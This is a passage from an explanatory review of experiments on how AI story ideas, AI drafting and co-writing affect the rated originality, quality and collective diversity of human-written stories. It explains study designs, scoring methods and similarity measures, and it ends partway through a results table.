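# Does AI writing assistance change the originality and quality of human-written stories? The experiments and their limits

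## What the experiments compare and how they score a story

A large language model ("model" below) is an AI system trained on text that produces new text in reply to a written request. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, researchers have run controlled experiments to test whether short stories written with a model's help are more original or better written than stories people write alone, and whether stories by different people become more alike.

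Comparing existing stories would not show how AI assistance changes them, because people who write with AI differ from people who do not in ways that can affect their writing. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, gave online workers a choice between a fixed fee for writing alone and a varying fee for writing with ChatGPT. Workers who were confident in their creative writing would give up about $1.01 of the fee to have ChatGPT draft a story for them, and less confident workers about $1.36. In an experiment by Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, the writers who kept most of the model's wording also reported more past experience with AI. If AI-assisted stories collected from the web were duller than the others, we could not tell from the collection whether AI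 had made them dull or weaker writers had used it more often.

Random assignment removes the second explanation. Researchers use a random number generator to choose who gets help, so each group has roughly the same proportion of confident writers, heavy readers, slow typists and people having a bad day. If the groups' stories differ by more than chance would produce, the help caused the difference.

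This protection covers only what the researchers randomised. Li, Liang and colleagues randomised which kind of help each worker was offered, but the workers then chose whether to take it. Their comparison of the finished texts therefore relies on statistical adjustment for characteristics such as age, education and writing confidence, and adjustment can correct only for measured differences. Self-selection can also affect a fully randomised experiment. If everyone in the AI group can use the model as much as they like, comparing heavy users with light users again means comparing different sorts of people, so Jo and Raghavan call that part of their analysis descriptive. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by comparing everyone who was offered help with everyone who was not, whether or not they accepted it.

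### Four ways to write the same story

The experiments differ a good deal in the kind of help writers get. Most fit one of four conditions, and an invented example shows how these differ. A writer has to produce a 300-word story set in a single night. It will be about a night-bus driver who finds a birthday card on the back seat, addressed to him.

In **unaided writing**, the comparison condition, the writer thinks up the driver and the card herself and writes every sentence. Participants in this group could secretly use ChatGPT, so some experiments take precautions. Jo and Raghavan made participants work in full-screen mode and blocked pasting from outside. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, logged keystrokes and discarded any text that appeared in the box without being typed. Cheating would make this group more like the AI group, so the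 effect of AI would usually look smaller than it is.

With an **AI story idea**, the writer presses a button and the model supplies the premise (the driver, the card, and perhaps a hint of who left the card). She then writes the whole story herself. Doshi and Hauser (2024) used this design in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* and did not let writers copy the idea into their text.

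In **AI drafting**, the model receives the assignment and returns a complete 300-word story about the driver and his card. The writer can submit it as it stands, rewrite the ending, or ask the model for a less sentimental driver. In the version that Li, Liang and colleagues built, the software passed the assignment to ChatGPT automatically, so the writer started by reading a draft. The same study also included editing, a much lighter form of help in which the person wrote the text and ChatGPT polished passages under a hidden instruction not to write any new content. With editing, the person still invents the story, as in unaided writing.

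In **iterative co-writing**, the writer and the model exchange ideas and text several times. The writer comes up with the driver, asks the model for five things the card might say, rejects four of them, writes an opening, has the model tighten it, asks for an ending, dislikes it and writes her own. Jo and Raghavan gave their writers a general-purpose assistant and let them use it however they liked, as long as they used it at least once. This freedom makes the condition more realistic but less clearly defined, because a writer can ask for one full draft and hand it in, which is effectively AI drafting. Researchers therefore need the session transcript as well as the finished story to tell how the writer used the model.

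The experimental conditions can be compared by which parts of the writing process the AI takes on. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 papers on AI writing support and sorted the tools using Flower and Hayes's 1981 model of writing. In that model, a writer plans (finds ideas, organises them and sets goals), translates (turns the plan into sentences), reviews the result, and monitors the process, deciding when to stop planning and start a paragraph. An AI story idea enters at the planning stage and leaves the rest to the person. When the AI writes the draft, it does the first round of planning and all of the first translating, so the person begins as a reviewer. Co-writing can involve the AI in any of these processes. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) makes a similar distinction. After help with ideas, people still select, interpret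 and put into words what the model offered, while direct co-writing moves part of the composing to the system.

If stories written from AI ideas resemble one another, the similarity must start with the premises. Edited AI drafts could resemble one another because of their premises, their sentences or both, so we can't predict the effects of AI drafts from a finding about AI ideas.

### What counts as creative

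Psychologists mostly use a two-part definition of creativity. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) defines a product as creative to the extent that it is both novel and an appropriate, useful, correct or valuable response to an open-ended task. This rules out a page of random words, which is novel but fails as a story, and a competent retelling of Cinderella, which contains nothing new.

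"Usefulness" has no plain meaning for a story, so researchers have to define it. Doshi and Hauser had readers score it through three questions: whether the story suited its intended audience, whether it could grow into a complete book, and whether a publisher would be likely to develop that book. Their novelty score averaged ratings of how novel, original and rare the story was. These are sensible choices, but usefulness in this sense is close to commercial promise, and a story that closely resembles an existing bestseller might score very well on it.

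Kim and Runco note in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the definition is widely accepted but has proved difficult to turn into a scoring rule. One difficulty is combining its two parts, novelty and usefulness. If each is rated on a nine-point scale and the ratings are averaged, a story with 1 for novelty and 9 for usefulness gets a 5, the same as a story with 5 for each, even though the definition requires both qualities and the first story has almost no novelty. Reporting the two ratings separately avoids this problem but leaves no single score for creativity.

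The **Consensual Assessment Technique**, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982, goes around the difficulty by leaving the weighing to readers. Its working definition is that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Hennessey and colleagues give the rules:

- The judges know the kind of work they are judging.
- They work alone, without training from the researcher and without a list of criteria.
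- Each judge sees the pieces in a different random order.
- They rate the pieces against one another and not against the best work in the field. (Next to Chekhov, nearly every story from an online volunteer would get the lowest mark, and the scores would be useless for comparing volunteers.)
- When researchers first apply the technique to a new sort of task, they also ask for ratings of technical skill, to check that the judges are not simply using "creative" as another word for "well made".

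The researcher then calculates how closely the judges agree. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) gives 0.70 as the accepted minimum, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The review also shows that the rules leave much open, including the size of the panel, which has ranged from two judges to more than a hundred.

Judges score each story relative to the others they read, so a 5 means roughly "average for this set". Researchers therefore have to mix the AI-assisted and unaided stories before judging begins. If separate panels read each kind, both might give an average of 5 even if one kind were more creative. For the same reason, if stories average 5 in one experiment and 6 in another, we can't tell from those scores which experiment produced the more creative stories.

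Experiments on AI help tend to follow the technique's general approach but relax its requirement that judges be experts. Li, Hu and colleagues, for instance, followed it in using a single overall creativity rating, on a seven-point scale, as their main measure, but recruited their readers from the general online population. Such readers are cheap and plentiful. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, urged caution about using them after finding that novices' and experts' ratings of student short stories correlated at only 0.71.

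Readers give the stories two kinds of score. *Rated originality* is how new or unusual a single story seems to them, and *quality* is how well written, well organised or enjoyable they find it. Researchers word the quality questions differently and use scales of different lengths, so a quality score means little without the question and scale used.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Readers' opinions about AI can also affect the marks they give. In **blind rating**, researchers do not tell readers which stories had AI help, though readers may still guess. The evidence on whether disclosure changes marks is mixed. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports lower marks for stories once readers learned that ChatGPT had generated content for them, whereas *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of author labels on ratings of short fiction.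 Blinding takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to skip it.

**Preregistration** means posting the hypotheses, design and planned analysis in a time-stamped public record before seeing the results. It guards against the habit of trying several analyses and remembering only the one that worked. This habit is a particular danger when researchers measure how alike stories are, because they can choose from a huge number of measures. Jo and Raghavan therefore named eleven measures in advance and looked at the pattern across them. Preregistration cannot fix a poor plan, as Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, but it does let readers see which analyses the researchers chose beforehand.

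A **standardised effect size** puts results from different scales into a common unit. The usual one, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups (the pooled standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples:

$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s_p}$$

Suppose fifty AI-assisted stories average 5.5, fifty unaided ones average 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.25. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations, and the correction barely changes it (*g* = 0.397). If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, about 66 in 100 assisted stories would beat the average unaided one, compared with 50 if assistance had no effect. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Using standard deviations lets us compare the size of differences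 on seven-point and nine-point scales, but ratings of "enjoyable" and "original" still measure different qualities.

### Measuring how alike the stories are

Everything so far concerns individual stories. *Collective diversity* is how different the stories in a group are from one another, and *homogenisation* is a fall in collective diversity.

Researchers usually measure it with **embeddings**. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a computer model trained for the purpose produces it in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point, and then compare two stories by the angle between their arrows. *Cosine similarity* does this. It equals 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles:

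$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here *a · b* means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products, and the bottom line divides out the lengths of the arrows. A story's likeness to the rest of its group is then its average cosine similarity to every other story there. For story *i*, with embedding *eᵢ*, in a group of *n* stories:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

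Jo and Raghavan use this score for their embedding measures. Averaging it over all the stories gives the group's score, and a higher score means the stories are more alike. Li, Hu and colleagues instead report one minus the average similarity, so a higher score means the stories are more diverse. They also compare only stories written to the same prompt, because otherwise a group with more prompts would look more diverse for reasons unrelated to AI.

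Three tiny embeddings of two numbers each are enough to see the formula at work. Story A, about two brothers quarrelling over a boat, sits at (1, 0). Story B, the night-bus driver and his card, sits at (0.8, 0.6). Story C, about a night nurse who receives a stranger's letter, sits at (0.6, 0.8). All three arrows have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of products:

- A and B: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80
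- A and C: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60
- B and C: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

The average of the three pairs is 0.787. Suppose A's writer now drops the boat and adopts B's premise. The same model might have suggested the night-bus driver to both writers. For simplicity, A's new position is identical to B's, (0.8, 0.6). A and B now score 1.00, A and C score 0.96, and B and C stay at 0.96, so the average rises to 0.973. On the reversed scale, diversity falls from 0.213 to 0.027.

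Meanwhile the readers' marks can go up. Suppose the bus driver suits A's writer far better than the boat did. Suppose too that the writers of B and C got help which sharpened their sentences and endings but left the content alone, so that in this simplified picture their positions stay put. With invented originality ratings out of nine, the outcome might look like this:

| Story | Average similarity to the others, before | After | Rated originality, before | After |
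|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.98 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.98 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.96 | 5 | 6 |
| Group average | 0.787 | 0.973 | 4.67 | 6.00 |

Every story has gained in rated originality, but the group has lost nearly all its variety. Both can happen because originality is rated one story at a time, while variety is measured by comparing the stories with each other. An experiment that reported only the ratings would not show the loss.

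In C's row, similarity rose from 0.78 to 0.96 only because A changed, even though C's subject stayed the same. Scores within a group therefore depend on one another, so a standard significance test, which treats each score as independent evidence, would make the result look more certain than it is. Jo and Raghavan account for this with a jackknife, which estimates the uncertainty by recalculating the result with one participant left out at a time.

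Similarity figures are also hard to compare across studies. Doshi and Hauser average the embeddings of all the other stories, then take the cosine between the story and that average. In the original trio, the average of A and C is (0.8, 0.4), which points in nearly the same direction as B, so B scores 0.98 by this method and 0.88 by the formula above. A different embedding model would also change the numbers. An embedding mixes what a text is about with how it is written, so a rise in similarity does not by itself show whether the writers now share plots or a prose style.

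How much ratings and diversity can diverge depends partly on how many stories each reader sees. Li, Hu and colleagues gave each reader eight stories out of 427. A reader who finds one story about a night-bus driver among those eight has no reason to mark it down for repetition, even if many of the other 419 have the same character. A judge who read all 427 probably would mark it down.

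## Experiments that offer writers AI story ideas

Most later work on AI help with stories responds to one experiment by Doshi and Hauser. They recruited members of the British public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked each to write an eight-sentence story suitable for readers aged about 15 to 24. The topic, drawn at random, was an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet.

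Of the 293 writers in the final sample, 95 wrote unaided, 100 could press a button to get one story idea, and 98 could press it up to five times. Each press sent GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, the same request for a three-sentence summary of a story on the writer's topic. Writers could not reword the request or reply to the model. Eighty-two of the 100 writers offered one idea took it, and 93 of the 98 offered up to five took at least one. The analysis was intention-to-treat, so it kept the 23 who declined in their assigned groups.

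A separate group of 600 people then rated six stories each, blind, and each story received between 9 and 14 sets of ratings. The stories varied a lot. The highest-rated story, from the five-idea group, is about a woman alone in a jungle with a headset that makes it hard to tell what is real. The story rated lowest for usefulness came from the same group, and its writer was asked for a jungle adventure but described a cup of lemonade falling on the floor.

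### How much the stories improved

The table gives the main results. The last column matters, because the published percentages do not all have the same base.

| Outcome and scale | Unaided average | Change with one idea | Change with up to five | Published as | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (1–9) | 3.85 | +0.207 | +0.311 | 5.4% and 8.1% | Unaided average |
| Usefulness (1–9) | 5.02 | +0.185 | +0.453 | 3.7% and 9.0% | Unaided average |
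| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | 89.96 | +0.871 | +0.718 | 10.7% and 8.9% | Range of unaided scores (8.10 points) |
| Similarity to an AI idea (0–100) | 82.85 | +4.29 | +4.11 | 5.2% and 5.0% | Unaided average |
| Ownership that readers granted the writer (1–9) | 7.74 | −1.96 | −2.40 | 25.4% and 31.0% less | Unaided average |

Offering writers five AI ideas raised their stories' ratings for novelty by about a third of a point and for usefulness by just under half a point. Readers also found these stories better written and more enjoyable, by nearly 0.4 points each, and more likely to have a surprising twist, but not funnier.

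These gains are modest, and the published p-values probably make them look more certain than they are. Doshi and Hauser accounted for correlation among the six ratings from each reader, but not among the dozen or so ratings of each story. Because writers were randomly assigned to groups, the experiment has 293 independent stories, not 3,519 independent ratings. The stories' average novelty ratings ranged from 1.54 to 6.56, which would fit a standard deviation of about 0.9 between stories. That would make the standard error of the five-idea gain roughly 0.13, compared with the published 0.087. The gains from five ideas would still be statistically significant, but the gains from one idea probably would not. Doshi and Hauser have put their data and code online, so anyone can check this properly.

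Writers' ratings of their own stories did not clearly differ between the groups. With only 293 self-ratings of each kind, the estimates are too uncertain to show whether writers missed an improvement that readers saw. For novelty, the five-idea group rated its stories 0.206 points lower than the unaided group did, with a standard error of 0.295, so a true rise as big as the one readers reported remains possible.

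### Who gained most

Before writing, all participants took the Divergent Association Task (DAT), a short test that Olson and colleagues published in 2021. It asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. The score is the distance between the words' embeddings, multiplied by 100. Someone who lists "cat", "dog" and "hamster" scores low, and someone who lists "cat", "thunder" and "tax" scores higher. Participants averaged 77.24, with a standard deviation of 6.48. Doshi and Hauser treat the score as a measure of inherent creativity. Ten words are limited evidence for that, but the score did predict ratings. In the unaided group, stories were rated about a quarter of a point more novel for each extra standard deviation in the writer's DAT score.

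With five AI ideas available, most of that link disappeared. Doshi and Hauser's fitted equations give an estimated novelty gain of about half a point for a writer one standard deviation below the average DAT score, and about 0.2 for a writer one standard deviation above it. For usefulness, the gains were roughly 0.8 and 0.2. They conclude that AI ideas equalise the scores of more and less creative writers, but the evidence comes mainly from the five-idea group. With one idea, the novelty gain was almost the same at every DAT score.

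The paper also reports that, among low scorers, ratings for how well written the stories were rose by "up to 26.6%" and ratings for enjoyment by up to 22.6%. The fitted equations produce those figures at a DAT score of about 65, which is nearly two standard deviations below the average, where there were few writers.

The high scorers' ratings had room to rise, so a ceiling on the scale does not explain why they gained so little. By the same equations, an unaided writer one standard deviation above the DAT average would score about 4.0 for novelty and 5.3 for usefulness, well below the eights and nines at the top of the scale. Even the best story in the experiment averaged only 6.56 and 7.67.

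Readers may withhold the highest marks from any eight-sentence story by an amateur, a softer ceiling that is harder to rule out. Going from 5 to 6 would then take more improvement than going from 3 to 4, so equal improvements in the stories would produce smaller rating gains for the better writers.

Other explanations don't involve scales. A writer who would have thought of a weak premise gains by using GPT-4's instead, while a writer with a good premise gains nothing and may lose. The gap between them closes because both now start from the same source, and neither has become more inventive. The DAT may also measure effort. Someone who rushes through ten words will probably rush through eight sentences, and a ready-made premise would help that person whatever their talent. Doshi and Hauser did not randomise creativity, so they cannot separate these possibilities.

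### How much variety the group lost

Stories in both AI groups were closer to the average of their group than unaided stories were. With one AI idea, the similarity score rose by 0.871 points, which is 10.7% of the distance between the least and most typical unaided stories and about 1% of the average score. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, mistakenly describe the similarity scores themselves as rising by 10.7% and 8.9%.

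Neither percentage is a good guide to the size of the effect, because the range depends on two extreme stories and the average depends on the embedding model, which here gave high scores to almost everything. When Doshi and Hauser compared unaided stories with AI ideas that their writers had never seen, the similarity still averaged 82.85. The useful part of the 0–100 scale therefore starts in the eighties, so a rise of less than one point is bigger than it looks. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points among unaided stories, which makes the loss of variety about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention.

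Among unaided stories, average novelty ranged over 4.57 points and average usefulness over 4.42. As a share of those ranges, offering writers five ideas raised novelty by about 7% and usefulness by about 10%, compared with 9% for the rise in similarity. The gain in individual creativity and the loss of collective diversity described in the paper's title are therefore similar in size, as far as such things can be compared. Going from one idea to five improved the ratings without making the stories any more alike, which suggests that the ratio of gain to loss is not fixed.

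The likely cause is **anchoring**, the tendency to stay near a starting point someone else supplied. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the AI idea its writer had received. They paired writers who had no AI idea with a random one that GPT-4 had produced for someone else on the same topic. Similarity averaged 87.59 for writers who took an idea and 82.89 for those who declined, practically the same as for the unaided group. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (2023), Doshi and Hauser also expressed the 4.29-point rise as 24.3% of the range among unaided stories, which makes it look about five times as large as the 5.2% in the published version. For writers who asked for several ideas, the comparison used only the first, so someone who rejected that one and wrote from the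 third would look less anchored than they were.

### How readers divided the credit

After the readers rated the stories, Doshi and Hauser told them which writers had received AI ideas and showed them those ideas. The researchers then asked how much each story reflected the author's own ideas and how strong a claim the author had to owning it. The average of the two answers fell by 25.4% in the one-idea group and by 31.0% in the five-idea group.

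Readers seem to have reacted to the use of AI more than to the amount. On average, they gave writers who were offered five ideas less ownership of their stories than writers who were offered one, but much of that difference may come from how many writers in each group took an idea. Eighteen per cent of the one-idea group never took one, against 5% of the five-idea group. If readers gave those writers the same ownership as unaided writers, then they rated the ownership of writers who did take an idea about 31% lower in one group and 33% lower in the other.

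Readers were less severe when asked about profits and about AI use in general. Asked to split imaginary profits between the writer and the makers of the AI tool, they gave the writer about 60%. More than half disagreed that a story stops being a "creative act" once AI has played any part in it, and 58.7% agreed that using AI for an initial idea is ethically acceptable. These results cover only readers' views of ownership and don't show whether the writers felt the stories were theirs.

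### Does the AI deserve the credit?

The unaided writers had neither AI nor a premise, and the other writers were offered both, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of having a premise. A three-sentence plot from a stranger, a friend or a book of writing prompts might have raised the ratings just as much. Having five premises to choose from is an advantage whatever their source.

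No group received premises written by people, matched to the AI premises in length and topic. If such a group did as well as the AI groups, the gain would come from having a premise rather than from AI. This group would also help explain the similarity between stories, because a hundred writers sharing a small stock of human premises would presumably write similar stories too.

This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as deciding whether to ask a chatbot for an idea before starting a story. The experiment roughly answers that question, but it does not support the stronger claim that AI ideas are better for creativity than other people's.

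### Is it a social dilemma?

Doshi and Hauser suggest that AI story ideas resemble a social dilemma, a situation like overfishing in which each person does best by making a choice that leaves everybody worse off when they all make it. Writers who learn that AI-inspired stories get better ratings will use AI more, and the more they use it, the less variety there will be among stories.

The experiment found a private gain and a fall in variety, but it does not show that the fall makes anybody worse off. Each reader saw only two stories per topic, and nobody asked readers to judge a whole collection. The incentive to use AI ideas is also an assumption, since these writers got no reward for high ratings and their own ratings did not indicate that they thought the ideas had helped.

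Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, turned the argument into a game. A writer gains some benefit *B* from using a model but pays a cost that rises with *X*, the number of other writers using it:

$$C(X)=\gamma\left(1-e^{-X\Delta}\right)$$

Here γ is the value of standing out, and Δ is how much more two model outputs overlap than two human outputs do. The writer uses the model if *B* is greater than *C*. Azad and Baten estimated Δ for three models on stories, slogans and unusual uses for household objects. Even at the lowest Δ they found, a writer loses 12.4% of γ if there is one other user, and 73.3% if there are ten.

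This game is milder than a true dilemma because a writer who abstains loses nothing when others adopt. If *B* is smaller than γ, identical writers would keep adopting until the loss equalled the benefit, leaving them no better or worse off than when they wrote alone. For adoption to cause a collective loss, as overfishing does, the model would need to include harm to readers or abstainers, and nobody has measured either for stories. The estimates of Δ also come from the AI models' own outputs. People who write from a premise add a good deal themselves, so their stories should overlap less.

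Nor does variety have to fall steadily as more people adopt. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as the average difference between two stories picked at random. If a share *x* of writers use AI, the pair may be two unaided stories, two assisted ones or one of each:

$$D(x)=(1-x)^2D_{\text{unaided}}+x^2D_{\text{assisted}}+2x(1-x)D_{\text{mixed}}$$

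Overall diversity can hold steady when only some writers use AI, because assisted stories may differ more from unaided ones than unaided ones differ from each other. Suppose the average difference is 0.20 between two unaided stories, 0.18 between two assisted stories, and 0.21 between an assisted story and an unaided one. Diversity then drops from 0.20 to 0.18 if every writer uses AI, but stays at 0.20 if half do.

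Nguyen and colleagues also collected stories of three to five sentences from people who started with AI ideas. If everyone worked this way, diversity would fall only slightly below that of unaided writing. It fell furthest when simulated users copied a finished AI story. The study also simulated adoption rates by mixing stories from separate groups, so no participant was responding to what other writers did. For story ideas, at least, the dilemma is still a hypothesis, though its first half is plausible.

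### Giving writers more varied ideas

In Doshi and Hauser's AI groups, all writers with the same topic got ideas from the same prompt to the same model. Wan and Kalman suspected that this, rather than AI itself, had made the stories alike. They gave GPT-4 the prompt for stories set on another planet 30 times and compared the plots in pairs. The average similarity was 90.99.

They then made ten **personas**, invented characters with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking, and had a newer model, GPT-4o, write 30 plots as each one. Plots by the same persona had an average similarity of 87.41, compared with 82.93 for plots by different personas. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots included aliens who communicate through balloon animals.

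Next, 97 people wrote eight-sentence stories with no plot, one plot or up to five. The software drew the plots at random from the pool of 300. This time the stories in the AI groups were no more alike than those in the unaided group. Their similarity to the group average was slightly lower, by 0.493 points with one plot and 0.356 with up to five, but neither difference was statistically significant.

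With groups of about 32 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Wan and Kalman put its power, the chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, at 55.4%. But with one plot, the margin of error runs from about −1.4 to +0.4, which excludes the rise of 0.871 that Doshi and Hauser found and suggests that the studies differed in more than sample size.

It is less clear that the personas caused the difference. Wan and Kalman did not include a group that received plots generated with the original request, so they compared their writers with different people who had used a different model about two years earlier. Including such a group would have settled the question within one experiment.

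They also suggest that varied ideas might make stories more diverse than unaided writing. One analysis of story pairs supports this for the one-plot group (a fall of 1.073 points, p = 0.019). A more cautious analysis, with one score per story, shows no reliable difference between the three groups (p = 0.103). Neither analysis shows a clear gain for the five-plot group. I consider this weak evidence that varied ideas increase diversity.

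A bigger gap is that nobody rated the stories, and variety is easy to get if quality doesn't matter. Wan and Kalman's experiment shows that people can write from AI premises without their stories becoming measurably more alike, but they acknowledge that they don't know whether the gains in creativity survive when the ideas are more varied.

### An experiment with metaphors

A larger experiment tested AI ideas by measuring both ratings and diversity, but for metaphors, not stories. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to complete sentences about experiences, such as sitting through their most boring class, by comparing them to something else, and to explain the comparison. About half were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other first languages.

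Some participants wrote alone. Others first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, with explanations, and could use one unchanged. This is closer to AI drafting than anything in Doshi and Hauser's design. A third group had to invent the metaphor themselves and then got AI suggestions only for the explanation.

AI metaphors made the results more alike. Average cosine similarity to the rest of the group rose from 0.421 to 0.457 among native speakers and from 0.398 to 0.451 among non-native speakers. When people supplied their own metaphor, similarity stayed close to the unaided level in both groups. This is evidence that the idea the AI supplied, and not just contact with AI, causes the convergence. It doesn't show whether human suggestions would have had the same effect.

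Non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when writing alone, but with AI ideas the difference was no longer detectable. Dong and Yakura's claim that AI ideas erased the difference is too strong, because the direct test of whether it had shrunk was not significant (p = 0.284).

Readers rated the metaphors blind, on sliders from 0 to 100. AI ideas raised the combined score for aptness and explanation by three to four points in both language groups. The score for novelty and surprise rose by 4.8 points among native speakers and hardly at all among non-native speakers. Here too, scores rose most at the weaker end. Among native speakers, the novelty score rose by 7.5 points at the bottom tenth of the distribution and by 4.5 at the top tenth, while non-native speakers gained only near the bottom. Readers had been told to use the whole slider and to give about as many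 marks below 50 as above, so scores bunching near the top are less likely to explain the smaller gains there than they would be on a nine-point scale. However, these figures compare whole groups rather than the same people with and without help.

Non-native speakers appeared to do best when they invented metaphors in their native language and let AI help with the explanation. Their ratings and the variety across the group were both higher than without AI. But participants chose which language to use, and only 84 of 228 chose their own, so those who did may have been better at metaphors to begin with.

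In Dong and Yakura's experiment, people who had AI help only with explaining their metaphors kept their ideas varied, but their wording converged. When each metaphor was measured together with its explanation, this group's work was clearly more alike than the unaided group's.

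## Experiments that vary who writes the draft

Four research teams let a model write some or all of the story, rather than only supply a premise. Each team varied how much of the writing it left to the person, so their experiments come closest to testing whether AI drafting and co-writing have different effects. All four teams published in 2024, so the models they used are now old.

### A polish or a full draft

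In the experiment by Li, Liang and colleagues, 379 American workers on Prolific had up to 45 minutes to write 200 to 250 words. Some wrote an argumentative essay on a subject such as taxing junk food. Others wrote a story around a prompt, such as a character who says "Let's go for a walk". The researchers offered 196 workers a choice between writing alone and starting from an AI draft. The other 183 chose between writing alone and having ChatGPT polish their own draft.

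Writing alone always paid $3. The assisted job paid a random amount between $1.50 and $4.50, which let the researchers work out what the help was worth to people. They fitted a curve to the workers' choices:

$$\Pr(\text{accepts help})=\Phi(\alpha+\beta\,\Delta w)$$

Here Δw is the pay for the assisted job minus $3, α and β are estimated from the data, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Half the workers accept the assisted job when α + βΔw equals zero, and the pay cut at that point is the value of the help. For stories, an AI draft was worth $1.24 and polishing was worth 6 cents. For essays, the figures were 45 cents and 17 cents.

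Less confident story writers would have given up 43 cents to have AI polish their drafts, while more confident ones wanted an extra 36 cents to accept it.

The table compares writers who had each kind of help with people who wrote alone, after adjusting for factors such as age, confidence and pay. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Outcome | Story, polished | Story, AI draft | Essay, polished | Essay, AI draft |
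|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | −0.8 | −1.5 | +0.9 | −3.8* |
| Mental load (1–5) | +0.31 | −0.10 | −0.38* | −0.31* |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | +0.09 | −0.10 | +0.17 | −0.48* |
| Pride in the text (1–5) | +0.30 | −0.06 | +0.16 | −0.60* |
| Felt ownership (1–5) | −0.20 | −0.75* | −0.08 | −1.32* |
| Language errors | −2.2* | −1.6* | −2.9* | −2.6* |
| Variety across texts | No clear change | Lower* | No clear change | Lower* |

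Essay writers who started from an AI draft saved time and enjoyed the work less. Neither effect was clear for story writers. The estimates are imprecise, so this is weak evidence that the effects differ between essays and stories. The loss of enjoyment was 0.38 points larger for essays than for stories, only about 1.6 times the standard error of that difference.

The story writers got no obvious benefit for their $1.24. They did not finish clearly sooner, find the work easier or feel more satisfied with the result. They had seen only a two-minute video about the tool when they chose, so the figure measures what they expected from it. Hope of a bonus may have contributed but can't be the main reason. The researchers promised $2 to anyone whose text readers rated in the top tenth for its topic, so the draft would have had to raise a worker's chance of winning by 62 percentage points to be worth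 $1.24 for the bonus alone.

Stories that began as AI drafts were more alike than stories people wrote alone, both in the average distance between a story's embedding and all the others (p = 0.021) and in the distance to its nearest neighbour (p = 0.043). Stories that people drafted and ChatGPT polished were more varied than AI-drafted ones on the first measure (p = 0.042). ChatGPT was told to add nothing new when it polished, so we would expect this difference if the similarity comes from letting the model invent the content. However, the comparison used only three story prompts, and participants chose their own kind of help.

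The random pay offers could have helped address the problem that workers chose whether to accept help. Workers offered $4.50 for the assisted job should accept help more often than those offered $1.50, for reasons unrelated to talent. Comparing everyone at one pay level with everyone at another would therefore be closer to a randomised test than adjusting for age and confidence, though better pay might also make workers try harder.

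The experiment leaves the question of quality open. Readers rated the texts to determine the bonuses, but Li, Liang and colleagues did not publish those ratings for each kind of help. They report only automatic measures, which do not assess whether a story is interesting. Both kinds of help reduced language errors, and neither changed a coherence score based on which words tend to occur together.

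### Who plans the story

Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, did publish readers' ratings, and they assigned people to each kind of help at random. Their participants were 285 students on a course about emerging technologies. On day 1, everyone wrote a 1,000-word story without AI. On day 2, after a lesson on prompting, everyone wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5, under one of three sets of rules:

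| Group | Idea | Outline | Text and edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | ChatGPT suggests, student picks | ChatGPT writes, student approves | ChatGPT writes, student approves |
| Human Creativity | Student | Student | ChatGPT writes, student approves |
| Copilot | Both | Both | Both |

Human Confirmation is a strict form of AI drafting in which students could reject what ChatGPT wrote and ask for another version, but could not offer their own ideas. Copilot is iterative co-writing, where students could write, edit or delegate at every stage. The most informative comparison is between Human Confirmation and Human Creativity. ChatGPT wrote every sentence in both groups, so a difference between their stories should come from who planned them.

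Four people rated each story without knowing its author or group. Two were fellow participants, and two came from a panel of nine students with some writing background. The table shows average overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the paper's unadjusted estimates.

| Group | Day 1, no AI | Day 2, with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | 4.92 | 4.77 | −0.15 |
| Human Creativity | 4.90 | 5.04 | +0.14 |
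| Copilot | 4.77 | 5.03 | +0.26 |

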